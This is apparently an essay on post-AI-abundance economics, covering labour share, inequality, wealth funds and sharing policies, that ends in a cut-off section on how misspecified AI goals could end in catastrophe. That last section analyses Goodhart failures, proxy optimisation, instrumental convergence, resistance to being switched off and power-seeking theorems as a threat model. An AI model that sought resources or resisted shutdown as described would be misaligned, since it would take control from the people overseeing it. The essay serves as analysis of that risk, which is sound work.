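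The two economists are arguing about how much income will go to human workers. For post-scarcity, it matters more whether the people who need care will get it. Machines could do much of the work. A patient who wants a correct diagnosis may not mind who makes it, and a robot that could lift and wash people safely would meet a material need. Technology cannot replace a human companion for someone who specifically wants one, but providing companions would take a modest amount of time. If one person in twenty wanted eight hours of human company a day, the other nineteen would each have to give about 25 minutes a day, or three hours a week. That is a fifth of the time Keynes thought people would want to work anyway. Volunteers might provide it, although nothing guarantees that they would.

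### Attention

Human attention would stay limited however rich a society became, because each hour of undivided attention that one person receives is an hour that someone else gives. The average person therefore cannot receive more than the average person gives. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) lists attention and care among the things that would remain scarce even if machines could do most intellectual work.

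AI can remove part of the scarcity of attention, because many people just want a patient listener or a good tutor. But it cannot give everybody a large human audience. If a million people watch one singer for an hour, that leaves a million fewer hours for other singers. As machines get better at entertaining people, human performers may find it harder to attract any audience at all.

People's own time would also stay scarce. Going to the theatre takes an evening as well as money, and that evening becomes more valuable as the alternatives improve. Trammell thinks this could eventually make some human performances unattractive even if they were free. Medicine could help by lengthening lives or reducing the need for sleep, but nobody could enjoy everything a very rich world had to offer.

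### Security

Most contests for rank are optional, but a country cannot safely opt out of an arms race. If two rivals each expand from 100 armed drones to 1,000, they have spent ten times as much without becoming any safer. Cheaper production makes the expansion easier but does not end the rivalry.

In his essay for Forethought, Trammell calls weapons, cybersecurity and legal services "contest goods", because their value depends on how much the other side has. Whether they absorb a growing share of income depends on how the contest works. In a lawsuit, the evidence may decide the case once both sides have competent lawyers, so further spending achieves little. In a war between machines, the larger force might win almost every time. Each side would then have a reason to keep adding to its forces however large they were, and military spending could take an ever larger share of the economy.

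This is the most serious form of lasting scarcity, because it can consume resources without limit and losing can be fatal. But it need not leave people hungry. Suppose humanity's energy use rose until waste heat equalled one per cent of absorbed sunlight, and armies took 99 per cent of that energy. The remainder would still be about two and a half times what 10 billion people need for a frugal but decent life. The danger is that governments would take the remainder too, or that somebody would use the weapons. Treaties could limit the spending if each side could check that the other was complying. Better surveillance might make such checks easier, though new technology might also make weapons easier to hide.

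### Does this defeat post-scarcity?

Health could become abundant, although critics of post-scarcity often list it with space, energy, security and status as things that never will. It differs from the others because one person's recovery takes nothing from anyone else's, and keeping a healthy person healthy would take a steady amount of resources. Space and energy are finite, but human needs would use only a small part of them unless the population grew without limit, as a population of copyable digital minds might.

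The critics are more convincing about behaviour. A few thousand dollars given to the right charity can save a life, yet most people in rich countries spend the money on themselves, partly to keep up with one another. If the desire for rank has no limit, no level of wealth ensures that rich people will feel they have enough to share. Something like Frase's rentism already exists, since owners charge for films and software that anyone could copy for nothing. Defenders of post-scarcity answer that growth has helped the poor anyway. Life expectancy has risen greatly, and campaigns such as the one against smallpox have used up some of the cheapest ways to save lives.

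Lasting scarcity rules out a world in which nobody lacks anything they want. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that everyone could have what they materially need without working. A shortage of shoreline or fame doesn't reduce the supply of food, and machines could in principle build enough homes and provide most care. But scarcity does make it less certain that people would share their wealth, because those who compete for status always have another use for their money.

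### The problem of purpose

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if the machines work and people share what they produce. He describes several kinds of utopia. In a post-scarcity utopia everyone has plenty, and in a post-work utopia machines do nearly all the jobs. In a post-instrumental utopia, people no longer need to make an effort for any practical purpose, even to improve themselves. For example, tiny robots could exercise their muscles overnight, and brain editing could teach them a language without study. In a plastic utopia, people can also reshape human nature, including their own moods and desires.

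Keynes feared that the loss of jobs would cause a general "nervous breakdown", because he thought most of the idle rich of 1930 had failed to find anything worth doing. Later evidence is more encouraging. According to Crafts, British people surveyed between 2011 and 2015 rated their satisfaction with life at about 7.8 out of 10 at ages 65 and 70, higher than at any age between 20 and 65. But this is only modest evidence about people who never had a career, because pensioners can look back on one and may feel that they have earned their rest.

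Bostrom thinks the loss of jobs is the easier problem, and that a culture that taught people to use leisure well could largely solve it. He finds the post-instrumental condition more troubling. Someone who quits a job to raise children still has something useful to do, but in that condition a machine would be better at raising them too.

His answers begin with pleasure. People could have far more intense experiences of beauty than anyone can now, and machines could set them demanding tasks, which he calls "artificial purpose". Climbing Everest already works this way, since a climber who wanted only to reach the top could hire a helicopter. His solution for people who need to make a difference to someone else is odder. As Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains, one person could promise to be sad unless a friend climbs the mountain, which would give the friend a real reason to climb it.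 People could also keep up religious rituals, or honour a grandmother's wish that her descendants remember her, because a robot cannot do these things for them.

*Book Review* doubts that sport would stay exciting once a computer could predict each athlete's results from genes and training. It also suggests that religion would lose much of its mystery if a superintelligence could work out which faith, if any, was true. Both claims assume that people would want to know the answers, but they might prefer not to run the prediction before a match.

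A deeper disagreement is about what makes a life meaningful. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, people have to produce something of value to live meaningful lives, and they could no longer do that if machines did everything better. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review also called *Deep Utopia*, finds this plausible but says Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against rival theories. Bostrom also doesn't explain how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning, and without that nobody can say whether the exchange is worthwhile.

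Other critics object that the book mostly describes what a modern Western academic would enjoy, and offers little to someone who lives for honour, victory or a long line of descendants. They also doubt that humans who contributed nothing would stay rich and in charge among far more capable beings. The second objection does bear on the endpoint's plausibility, but it concerns people's usefulness to others rather than their sense of purpose.

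Loss of purpose mainly makes post-scarcity less appealing, since a bored person can still have everything they materially need. It would make post-scarcity less plausible only if it led people to abandon the arrangement or stopped them from maintaining it. Voters who hated idleness might, for example, reserve teaching or nursing for humans. This would reduce output somewhat, but the society would still be post-scarcity as long as anyone could turn those jobs down and live comfortably.

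Falling birth rates could be a greater threat. Trammell cites an argument that people have fewer children partly because other ways to spend time keep improving, while raising a child is about as enjoyable as it ever was. If machines kept making leisure more attractive, a society could meet all its members' material needs and still shrink with each generation.

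## Would abundance be shared?

Most people earn their income by working, or depend on someone who does. This spreads income fairly widely, because each person has only their own labour to sell. Capital, which includes machines, buildings and every other input to production except labour, is different because people can accumulate it and families can keep it for generations. If AI takes over the work, income will go to the owners of capital. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect inequality to rise steeply in that case unless governments step in.

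The labour share has already fallen in the United States. In the second quarter of 2026, workers received 52.8 per cent of the income of businesses outside farming, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that the share was 66.2 per cent in late 1960. AI seems to have had little to do with the fall so far. In Roytburg's (2026) *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, the economist Gregory Daco attributes the fall to a decade of older automation, tighter hiring and capital spending.

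A smaller labour share doesn't have to mean lower pay. If output doubles while the share falls from 60 to 50 per cent, workers as a group earn two-thirds more. Whether pay would fall depends on how closely machines can replace people.

### Why machines used to raise wages

The elasticity of substitution, σ, can describe machines and people as well as tasks. It is low when machines are useless without people to run them, and high when machines can stand in for people. In the standard model,

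capital income ÷ labour income = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K is the amount of capital, L is the number of workers and c is a constant. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the owners' share shrinks as capital piles up. If σ is above 1, their share grows.

Suppose that capital starts with a third of all income and then increases tenfold, while the number of workers stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 0.5, the labour share rises from 67 to 95 per cent and wages double. Capital owners' total income falls by four-fifths, because the extra capital is of little use without more workers. If σ is 2, the labour share falls to 39 per cent, yet wages still rise by about 70 per cent. If capital instead increases a thousandfold at the same σ, the labour share falls to 6 per cent and wages are eleven times as high as at the start.

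Wages fall only when machines become very close substitutes for people. If a robot can do everything a worker does for $2,000 a year, no employer has a reason to pay the worker more than that. As robots get cheaper, the most an employer would pay falls too, and it could fall below the cost of food.

In December 2025 Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used this reasoning in *Capital in the 22nd Century* to revive Thomas Piketty's disputed theory of inequality. Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without end unless governments redistribute heavily, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which finds that capital has not been an easy substitute for labour, at least in the United States. When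 the rich accumulated capital, they therefore drove down their own returns and pushed up everyone else's wages. Full automation would remove this check on inequality, and they expect labour's share of income to fall towards zero.

An elasticity above 1 is not enough to take capital's share that far. Albrecht (2026) points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must keep growing for ever relative to the workforce. People build another machine only if it will earn enough to cover its loss in value and the return they want for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want 3 per cent, the next machine must earn 33 per cent a year, however many machines already exist. If the return falls below that, capital stops accumulating, and its share might settle at 70 or 80 per cent.

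I think the 33 per cent hurdle is lower than it looks. Chips lose value quickly mainly because better ones replace them, so the same savings buy more computing every year. The machines needed for a given amount of work can earn less each year and still be worth building, because they also cost less to build. But Albrecht is right that easy substitution doesn't guarantee a labour share of zero, and an economy could spend decades somewhere in between.

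Demand for human company might also keep up labour's share of income. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson notes that 81 per cent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1 per cent do now, and that displaced workers found jobs nobody had imagined. He expects people to keep paying for art, podcasts and courtship from other people. The farming precedent is weak, because displaced farm workers moved to jobs that machines couldn't do, and transformative AI could do most new jobs as well. That would leave work that customers value because a person does it. People with no capital could live on such work only if enough people with money wanted to hire them.

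Thompson also asks why it would matter who owned the robots if every material desire were met. It matters because someone with no wages, savings or benefits can't buy even a loaf that costs a penny.

### Who would own the machines

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of those shares and the poorer half own 1 per cent. Housing makes up about half of the wealth of poorer Americans, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to an automated economy.

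Trammell and Patel suggest that if all income came from capital and everyone saved and invested equally well, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But the rich save more and can buy into companies that the public can't, so inequality could rise further. Over a century, a fund that earns 10 per cent a year will grow about six times as much as one that earns 8 per cent.

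Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. One reason is that much of a modern firm's value lies in technology it keeps secret. Large investors can send experts to examine that technology, but small savers have to guess what it is worth. Ordinary people may soon be able to buy shares in the leading AI companies, since Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, says OpenAI and Anthropic are getting closer to listing on the stock market. But these buyers will have missed the years when the companies grew fastest.

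Full automation would be worse still for poor countries. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported machines and methods could make their many workers far more productive. If machines don't need workers, cheap labour gives investors no reason to build factories there. Trammell and Patel conclude that countries' relative incomes would roughly follow the capital they started with. Natural resources would help only a little, since they earn about 5 per cent of world income and foreigners own much of what lies in poor countries. India and Malawi, which still need to produce more, would lose the route by which South Korea and China grew rich.

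All of this assumes that the law will keep protecting human owners. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that the conclusion follows from Trammell and Patel's premises but finds the premises absurd. He argues that machines able to do everything would also be better at managing money, so AI systems with the right to own property would end up with most of it, and stronger ones might ignore human property altogether. Thompson finds it odd to imagine such powerful AI under the property law of 2025. If property rights gave way, control could pass to voters who want a fairer division or to whoever commands the machines, so these doubts don't make broad sharing more likely.

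### How small a levy would be enough

World output is roughly $14,000 per person per year. If it grew tenfold, to $140,000, a 5 per cent levy would fund a payment of $7,000 a year to every person on Earth, or $28,000 for a family of four. Paying the same amount today would take half of world output. A tenfold increase takes about 120 years at 1.9 per cent annual growth and about 16 years at 15 per cent.

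Such a levy would slow growth slightly. In the earlier example, a fully automated economy grows by 3 per cent a year. If a government takes 5 per cent of the output and the recipients spend it all, growth falls to 2.6 per cent. After fifty years the economy is 18 per cent smaller than without the levy, but still more than three and a half times its original size.

Mowshowitz also concludes, without doing the arithmetic, that a very small tax would be plenty if people could still collect it. The obstacle is political, and national borders are a large part of it. If every economy grew tenfold and each country shared 5 per cent of its income only among its own people, Americans would get about $45,000 a year each, Indians less than $1,500 and Malawians about $300. To bring everyone up to $7,000, the United States would have to send abroad about 4 per cent of its national income, whereas rich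 countries gave about a third of 1 per cent in official aid in 2024. Americans would still have well over $800,000 each, but people who compete for rank may not feel they have any to spare.

### Ways to share, and ways to undo them

Governments could share the output of machines in several ways, but each needs somebody's consent, and a later government or a clever owner could undo it.

| Instrument | Who must agree | What could undo it |
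|---|---|---|
| Taxes on capital or computing | Most countries that owners could move to | A large country that charges less |
| Public wealth fund | One legislature, and the courts if it takes shares | A government that raids it, or firms that fail |
| Universal dividend | One legislature, often every year | Cuts, or payments that lag behind prices |
| Universal services | One legislature, and the people who provide them | Slow underfunding |
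| Shares for everyone before the transition | One legislature, while most voters still work | Recipients who sell, or new firms outside the scheme |

Trammell and Patel favour a steep global tax on capital, which they call essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. The tax would have to be global because owners can put their new machines wherever taxes are lowest, and higher returns let them shift their capital faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax. If the investor then invests only in the other country, they will have twice as much capital there as in the first after about a decade at a return of 5 per cent a year, or after one year at 100 per cent.

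Countries can sometimes cooperate on tax. More than 130 of them agreed in 2021 on a minimum rate of 15 per cent for large companies, but in 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals from much of it. Big countries can also threaten a small tax haven with sanctions today, but Trammell and Patel worry that the haven might outgrow them if it attracted enough self-building machines.

Albrecht objects that even a perfectly global tax could hurt the people it is supposed to help. If savers insist on earning 4 per cent after tax and a government takes half, machines must earn 8 per cent before tax. People build fewer machines until returns reach that level, and workers with fewer machines produce and earn less. This objection is serious while most people live on wages, though a dividend from the tax could make up some or all of the loss. It weakens as the labour share approaches zero,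 because there are hardly any wages left to reduce.

Growiec and colleagues examine which kind of capital is worth taxing. In their model, production needs both thinking and physical equipment. Once AI can supply nearly unlimited thinking, chips and robots become the scarce input and their owners collect almost all the income. A token tax, charged on each use of an AI model, would therefore raise money early on but become irrelevant later. Selling permits to build chips and robots would work much like taxing them, but would be harder to dodge because the owner pays before building anything. Land can't move abroad to escape a tax, but a tax on natural resources can't raise more than they earn. Those earnings are 5 per cent of world income, so taking all of them would only just pay for the $7,000.

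A public wealth fund avoids some of these problems by owning part of the machines. In June 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a fund that would pay dividends and provide money for housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). The largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent in their own stock (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) puts the fund at about $7 trillion and the first annual dividend at 5 per cent of that, or $1,000 per person. At that rate, a dividend of $7,000 would require a fund seven times as large.

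Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested that leading AI companies each give a 5 per cent stake to such a fund, according to the blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*. On the same assumptions, that would pay each American about $100 a year. OpenAI's broader proposals, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), include a levy on companies that replace workers with machines and a shift from payroll taxes towards taxes on profits and capital gains, as *OpenAI unveils new deal blueprint for superintelligence* reports. In Britain, the member of parliament Liam Byrne (2026) has called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine*.

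Tilo (2026) reports in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* that most Americans think AI companies should hand over half their stock. Support in a poll is easier to win than a vote in Congress, but the result suggests that voters would at least consider the idea.

The fund's holdings matter as much as its size. If Growiec and colleagues are right, a fund that held shares only in AI developers could miss most of the income, which would go to the owners of chips and robots. A one-time transfer of stock would also miss companies that don't exist yet. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's version would invest in the wider economy as well as in AI companies, which would make it safer in this respect.

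A government that owns half of an industry also has a reason to regulate it lightly. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a public fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making profits. If so, the public could share the companies' losses.

Governments can cut a dividend even when it is popular. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. The state's constitution protects the fund but not the payments, and in 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half to help close a budget gap. Payments can also fall behind other incomes without anyone cutting them. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, model a mild American boom in which AI raises everybody's income in proportion.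 After thirty years, federal debt is 39 percentage points of GDP lower than it would be without the boom. About 30 of those points come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy, partly because pensions rise with prices rather than wages once people retire. A dividend that followed the same rule would still cover basic needs, but the people who relied on it would fall further behind everyone else.

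Governments could instead provide housing, healthcare and schooling directly. This protects people when the price of care rises, which a fixed payment does not. Services can also be hard to abolish once most voters use them. Britain's National Health Service, for example, has survived every change of government since 1948. But a government can let waiting lists grow without repealing anything, and people who depend on the government for their home may hesitate to oppose it.

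Growiec and colleagues prefer universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share in the income from capital. Unlike a fixed payment, it grows automatically with the economy, and it is the only policy they survey that changes who owns the machines. People must not be able to sell their shares, or ownership would soon concentrate again. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many sold them cheaply. Handing out shares would be easier before the transition than after it, because AI companies are worth less now than they would be then, nobody knows for certain which owners would lose most, and workers can still strike.

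### Citizens whose work the state doesn't need

Some scholars think democracy depends on workers' ability to strike. In the account Trammell and Patel discuss, industrialisation gave masses of workers who could organise power, which they used to win the vote. If machines made their work unnecessary, workers might lose the vote. Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to cause damage, which may remain widespread. I don't find that reassuring. Mowshowitz expects people's useful capacity for violence to disappear along with their economic value, and a government that did fear its citizens' weapons would have a reason to control them more tightly.

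Oil states offer a partial test, because an oilfield can earn a fortune with few workers. Equatorial Guinea became one of the richest countries in Africa per person after oil production took off in the 1990s, yet much of its population stayed poor while the president's family lived in luxury. In a 2001 study of 113 countries, the political scientist Michael Ross found that dependence on oil exports was associated with authoritarian rule, as one would expect if governments stop listening to people whose taxes they don't need.

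Norway is the best-known example on the other side. Its oil fund is worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per inhabitant, and helps to pay for public services. But Norway was a stable democracy when drillers found its first big oilfield in 1969, whereas Equatorial Guinea was already a dictatorship when it found oil. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed individual countries over long periods, found in 2011 that oil did not generally make them less democratic. The institutions a country has before the money arrives may matter more than the money, which is another reason to settle the rules for sharing early.

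The Gulf monarchies don't fit the simple claim. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates hardly need their citizens' work, because foreigners do most of it, yet they give citizens free schooling and healthcare and well-paid government jobs. The foreigners, who make up nearly nine in ten residents, get far less. Democratic governments likewise support pensioners without needing their work.

Gulf rulers still need loyalty. When revolts spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. Its human soldiers and police had relatives among the public and might have refused to fire on a crowd. Trammell and Patel accept that a robotic army could make revolutions much easier to suppress. No oil state has had a robotic army, so the generosity of the Gulf monarchies is poor evidence about how a ruler who needs neither workers nor soldiers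 would behave.

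## How can a misspecified goal end in catastrophe?

A ruler with a robotic army is dangerous because the machines do what he wants. The argument for catastrophe from misaligned AI starts with machines that do something slightly different from what anybody wants. It has four steps:

1. People give an optimiser its goal through a proxy, because they can't write down everything they care about.
2. Strong optimisation pulls the proxy apart from what people care about.
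3. For most goals, an optimiser does better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off.
4. A capable enough optimiser can make the result permanent.

Proxy measures failed long before computers existed. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* opens with a case from 1902, when French officials in Hanoi feared bubonic plague and offered a reward for every dead rat. People responded by breeding rats, so the number of dead rats stopped being a reasonable measure of progress.

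This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted such failures into four kinds. In regressional failure, the proxy partly reflects luck. If luck and ability contribute equally to the variation in exam scores, a candidate who scores 20 points above average is probably only about 10 points better than average. Causal failure comes from acting on a proxy that doesn't cause what people want. For example, handing out umbrellas won't end a drought. In adversarial failure, someone else exploits the proxy, as the rat breeders did. Extremal failure happens when optimisation reaches conditions in which the proxy no longer works. For example, some extra vitamin A helps a malnourished child, but too much is poisonous.

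Regressional failure is usually just disappointing, since the top scorer may still be the best person to hire. Extremal failure matters most for catastrophe, because a very capable optimiser could take the world into conditions that nobody has tested. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues more generally that optimising a proxy can break its correlation with the intended result, especially as the optimiser becomes more powerful.

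### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this worry mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, such as health, leisure and clean air. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute, and more of any attribute is better if nothing else changes. Because resources are limited, only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C is a cost function that rises with every attribute. Once C(s) reaches 0, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.

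Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a person who can't list every attribute of the world they value, and so gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of them. The robot then changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as possible. They prove that if this process settles in a final state, every valued attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value.

Suppose the proxy leaves out clean air, and the air is still cleaner than its minimum. The robot could let the air get a little dirtier and use the resources this frees to increase something the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the robot has not yet maximised it.

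An example with three goods shows how harmful this can be. Each unit of a good uses one unit of a budget of 30, and the value of the result is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three quantities. Each doubling of a good therefore adds the same value, so losing a unit matters much more when little of that good is left. The optimiser's proxy includes only the first two goods.

| Case | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Value |
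|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6.9 |
| Third good has a floor of 1 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 1 | 5.3 |
| Third good has a floor of 0.01 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Third good has a floor of 0.0001 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 0.0001 | −3.8 |

The loss may not show at first, so someone who checks partway through may conclude that the proxy is working well. Suppose the person starts with 5 of each good, worth 4.8 in total, and half the budget is unspent. If the optimiser uses the spare budget first, the two goods in its proxy rise to 12.5 each and the value rises to 6.7. The optimiser then cuts the third good down to a floor of 0.01, and the value falls to 0.8.

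### How large the loss can be

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or bad. Formally, for every level of value u, the states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and are worth at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. This holds, roughly, when each extra unit of an attribute matters less as people get more of it. The second condition is that some attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough floor. For any incomplete proxy and any level of value, however low, a sufficiently low floor then guarantees that full optimisation ends at or below that level.

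The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that floors may not be low. In the three-goods example, a person who starts with 5 of each ends up better off if the floor is 1, even though the optimiser ignores the third good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own illustration is a video service whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If none of the four can fall below zero, a system that pursues only revenue and engagement ends with 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1, which is bad for a video service but hardly a catastrophe.

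Neth also objects that the compactness condition rules out any scale of value with a worst possible outcome, although proxies can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a simpler condition, that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today and every possible world in which it falls to that minimum is worse than the present one. If this condition holds, full optimisation leaves people worse off than if they had never switched the machine on.

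This version is a better foundation for the argument. It no longer implies an unlimited loss, but the argument doesn't need one. Oxygen in the air satisfies the condition, since no amount of wealth would make up for an atmosphere that nobody could breathe. Both versions describe where optimisation ends up but not how long it takes, so a civilisation might have centuries to notice the problem.

### Putting everything in

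Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a proxy can include every attribute people value and still do great damage if it gets the trade-offs wrong. For every state in which no attribute can rise unless another falls, some proxy that gives weight to all the attributes ranks that state highest. A restaurant's AI whose goal includes both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction could therefore serve as many meals as possible, all of them horrible.

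The proxy's mathematical form matters as much as its weights. Suppose a proxy adds up the three goods in the earlier example but values a unit of the third 1 per cent less than a unit of either of the others. The optimiser still leaves the third good at its floor, because spending its budget on the others always raises the proxy slightly more. If the proxy used logarithms, as the person's real values do, the same 1 per cent error would do almost no harm. So some small mistakes in a goal ruin everything while others hardly matter, and the popular idea that any small mistake is ruinous is too strong.

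Testing doesn't remove the problem either. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which allow four settings. An AI could agree with its designers about three of them but rank the fourth, a crash, above the others. Twenty switches would allow more than a million settings, and the AI might be wrong about only one. Cross and colleagues prove that bad proxies exist, but they stress that they have no estimate of how likely training is to produce one. They also admit that the proxy in one of their main proofs isn't natural. It matches human values except that it gives a very high score to a narrow region around the worst possible state.

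Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a safe goal would need. They study an AI with a fixed goal that scores only outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. A robot that acts at random will probably just fall over, so the danger comes from competence. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the whole world. Under their assumptions,

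bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D

where p is the average chance that a capable AI could bring about a particular outcome, taking the most attainable one, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p is there because a safe outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to supply a long list of alternatives.

Marklund and colleagues conclude that the amount would be prohibitive, but the formula doesn't always give such a large answer. When safe outcomes are rare, D is about V × log₂(1/ε), where V is the lowest acceptable performance on a scale up to 1, and ε is roughly the performance to expect from an AI with a random goal. If V is a half and both ε and p are one in a million, the requirement is about ten million bits. That is around a megabyte, or the text of a long novel, and developers train AI on millions of times as much text. Marklund and colleagues get their enormous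 figures by supposing that it could take terabytes to specify a single safe outcome. They also assume that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others, or at least nothing about any outside the same cluster, although people can generalise from one case to others, as when a child who learns not to hit her brother also knows not to hit her cousins.

### Remedies inside the model

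Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse ways to prevent the loss. The simplest is to make the robot leave everything outside its proxy unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. A person who starts with 5 of each good ends with 12.5, 12.5 and 5, worth 6.7, close to the best possible 6.9. This is difficult because the robot has to avoid disturbing a very long list of things that nobody has written down.

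Another remedy is to let people give the robot a new proxy at regular intervals or switch it off. This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the robot might wreck something important for a tiny gain before the first check, so the safest choice would be never to start it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot doesn't waste resources. People can then choose the attributes where extra resources would currently do the most good, and things are guaranteed to improve for a while, as long as the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast people respond.

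Combining the remedies leads to the best outcome. At each check, people pick the attributes where extra resources would do the most and the least good, and the robot shifts resources between those two while leaving the others unchanged. Starting from 12.5, 12.5 and 5, it would first even out the first and third, giving 8.75, 12.5 and 8.75. The next trade would give 10.6, 10.6 and 8.75, and further trades would approach 10 of each.

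Neth finds the assumptions hard to accept. People would have to know how much every attribute mattered at every moment, and if they knew that, they would hardly need a proxy. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes training an AI on many proxies and studying whether its success extends to proxies it hasn't seen, though even a large number of proxies could all miss the same important thing. Neth suggests a more modest rule, which is to let the AI optimise and stop it when life starts getting worse. People would only need to know whether life was getting better or worse, but even this can be difficult to judge if the harm takes years to appear or might have another cause. The rule also requires an AI that lets people stop it.

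### Wouldn't a capable AI know what we meant?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible. It gives every living person tumours, because that is the quickest way to run the trials. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) proposed this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He argues that dramatic mistakes are easy to imagine when programmers must write a goal as a formula, but much less likely in a system that understands ordinary instructions and morality.

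The standard reply is Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. An AI could understand what people want without wanting it too, much as a confidence trickster understands his victims. Neth notes that even an AI with perfectly coherent preferences could kill everyone.

Thorstad can accept all of that, because orthogonality concerns which minds are possible, and developers don't pick minds at random. If an AI already understands human values well, training may only need to make it act on them, which could be far easier than writing the values down. But developers train an AI by scoring its behaviour, and the score is another proxy. An AI that understands people well also understands what will please whoever is scoring it, so better understanding makes crude mistakes less likely but doesn't rule out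 subtler ones.

### Resources and staying switched on

A machine that proves theorems and a machine that grows roses would both do better with more money and more computers, and both would fail if somebody turned them off. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI would tend to protect itself and acquire resources for this reason. Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 into the thesis of instrumental convergence, according to which many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims help with many final goals in many situations.

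Thorstad argues that this thesis combines separate claims. An AI system could find power useful without wanting it enough to disempower humanity permanently, which catastrophe would require. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous.

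This objection shows that instrumental convergence is not dangerous by itself. But Thorstad refrains from robbing banks because his goals include the things a robbery would damage. An AI whose goal left out human welfare would have no such reason to hold back. The danger arises because power is useful for almost any goal, including one that leaves out something vital.

Training could also teach an AI to seek power for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that if a proxy gives even a small reward for reaching a useful stepping stone, the best strategy can be to stay there and never pursue the real goal. Thorstad describes an experiment with a similar result, in which an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. He replies that the system was very simple and that any current language model could explain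 the mistake.

### The theorem about power

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of instrumental convergence. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, gets a reward that depends on the state it is in, and always acts in the best possible way for its goal. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward in that state and V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get from there onwards. The discount rate γ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is an average over the goals the agent might have. Power is thus the ability to do well in future, whatever the agent turns out to want.

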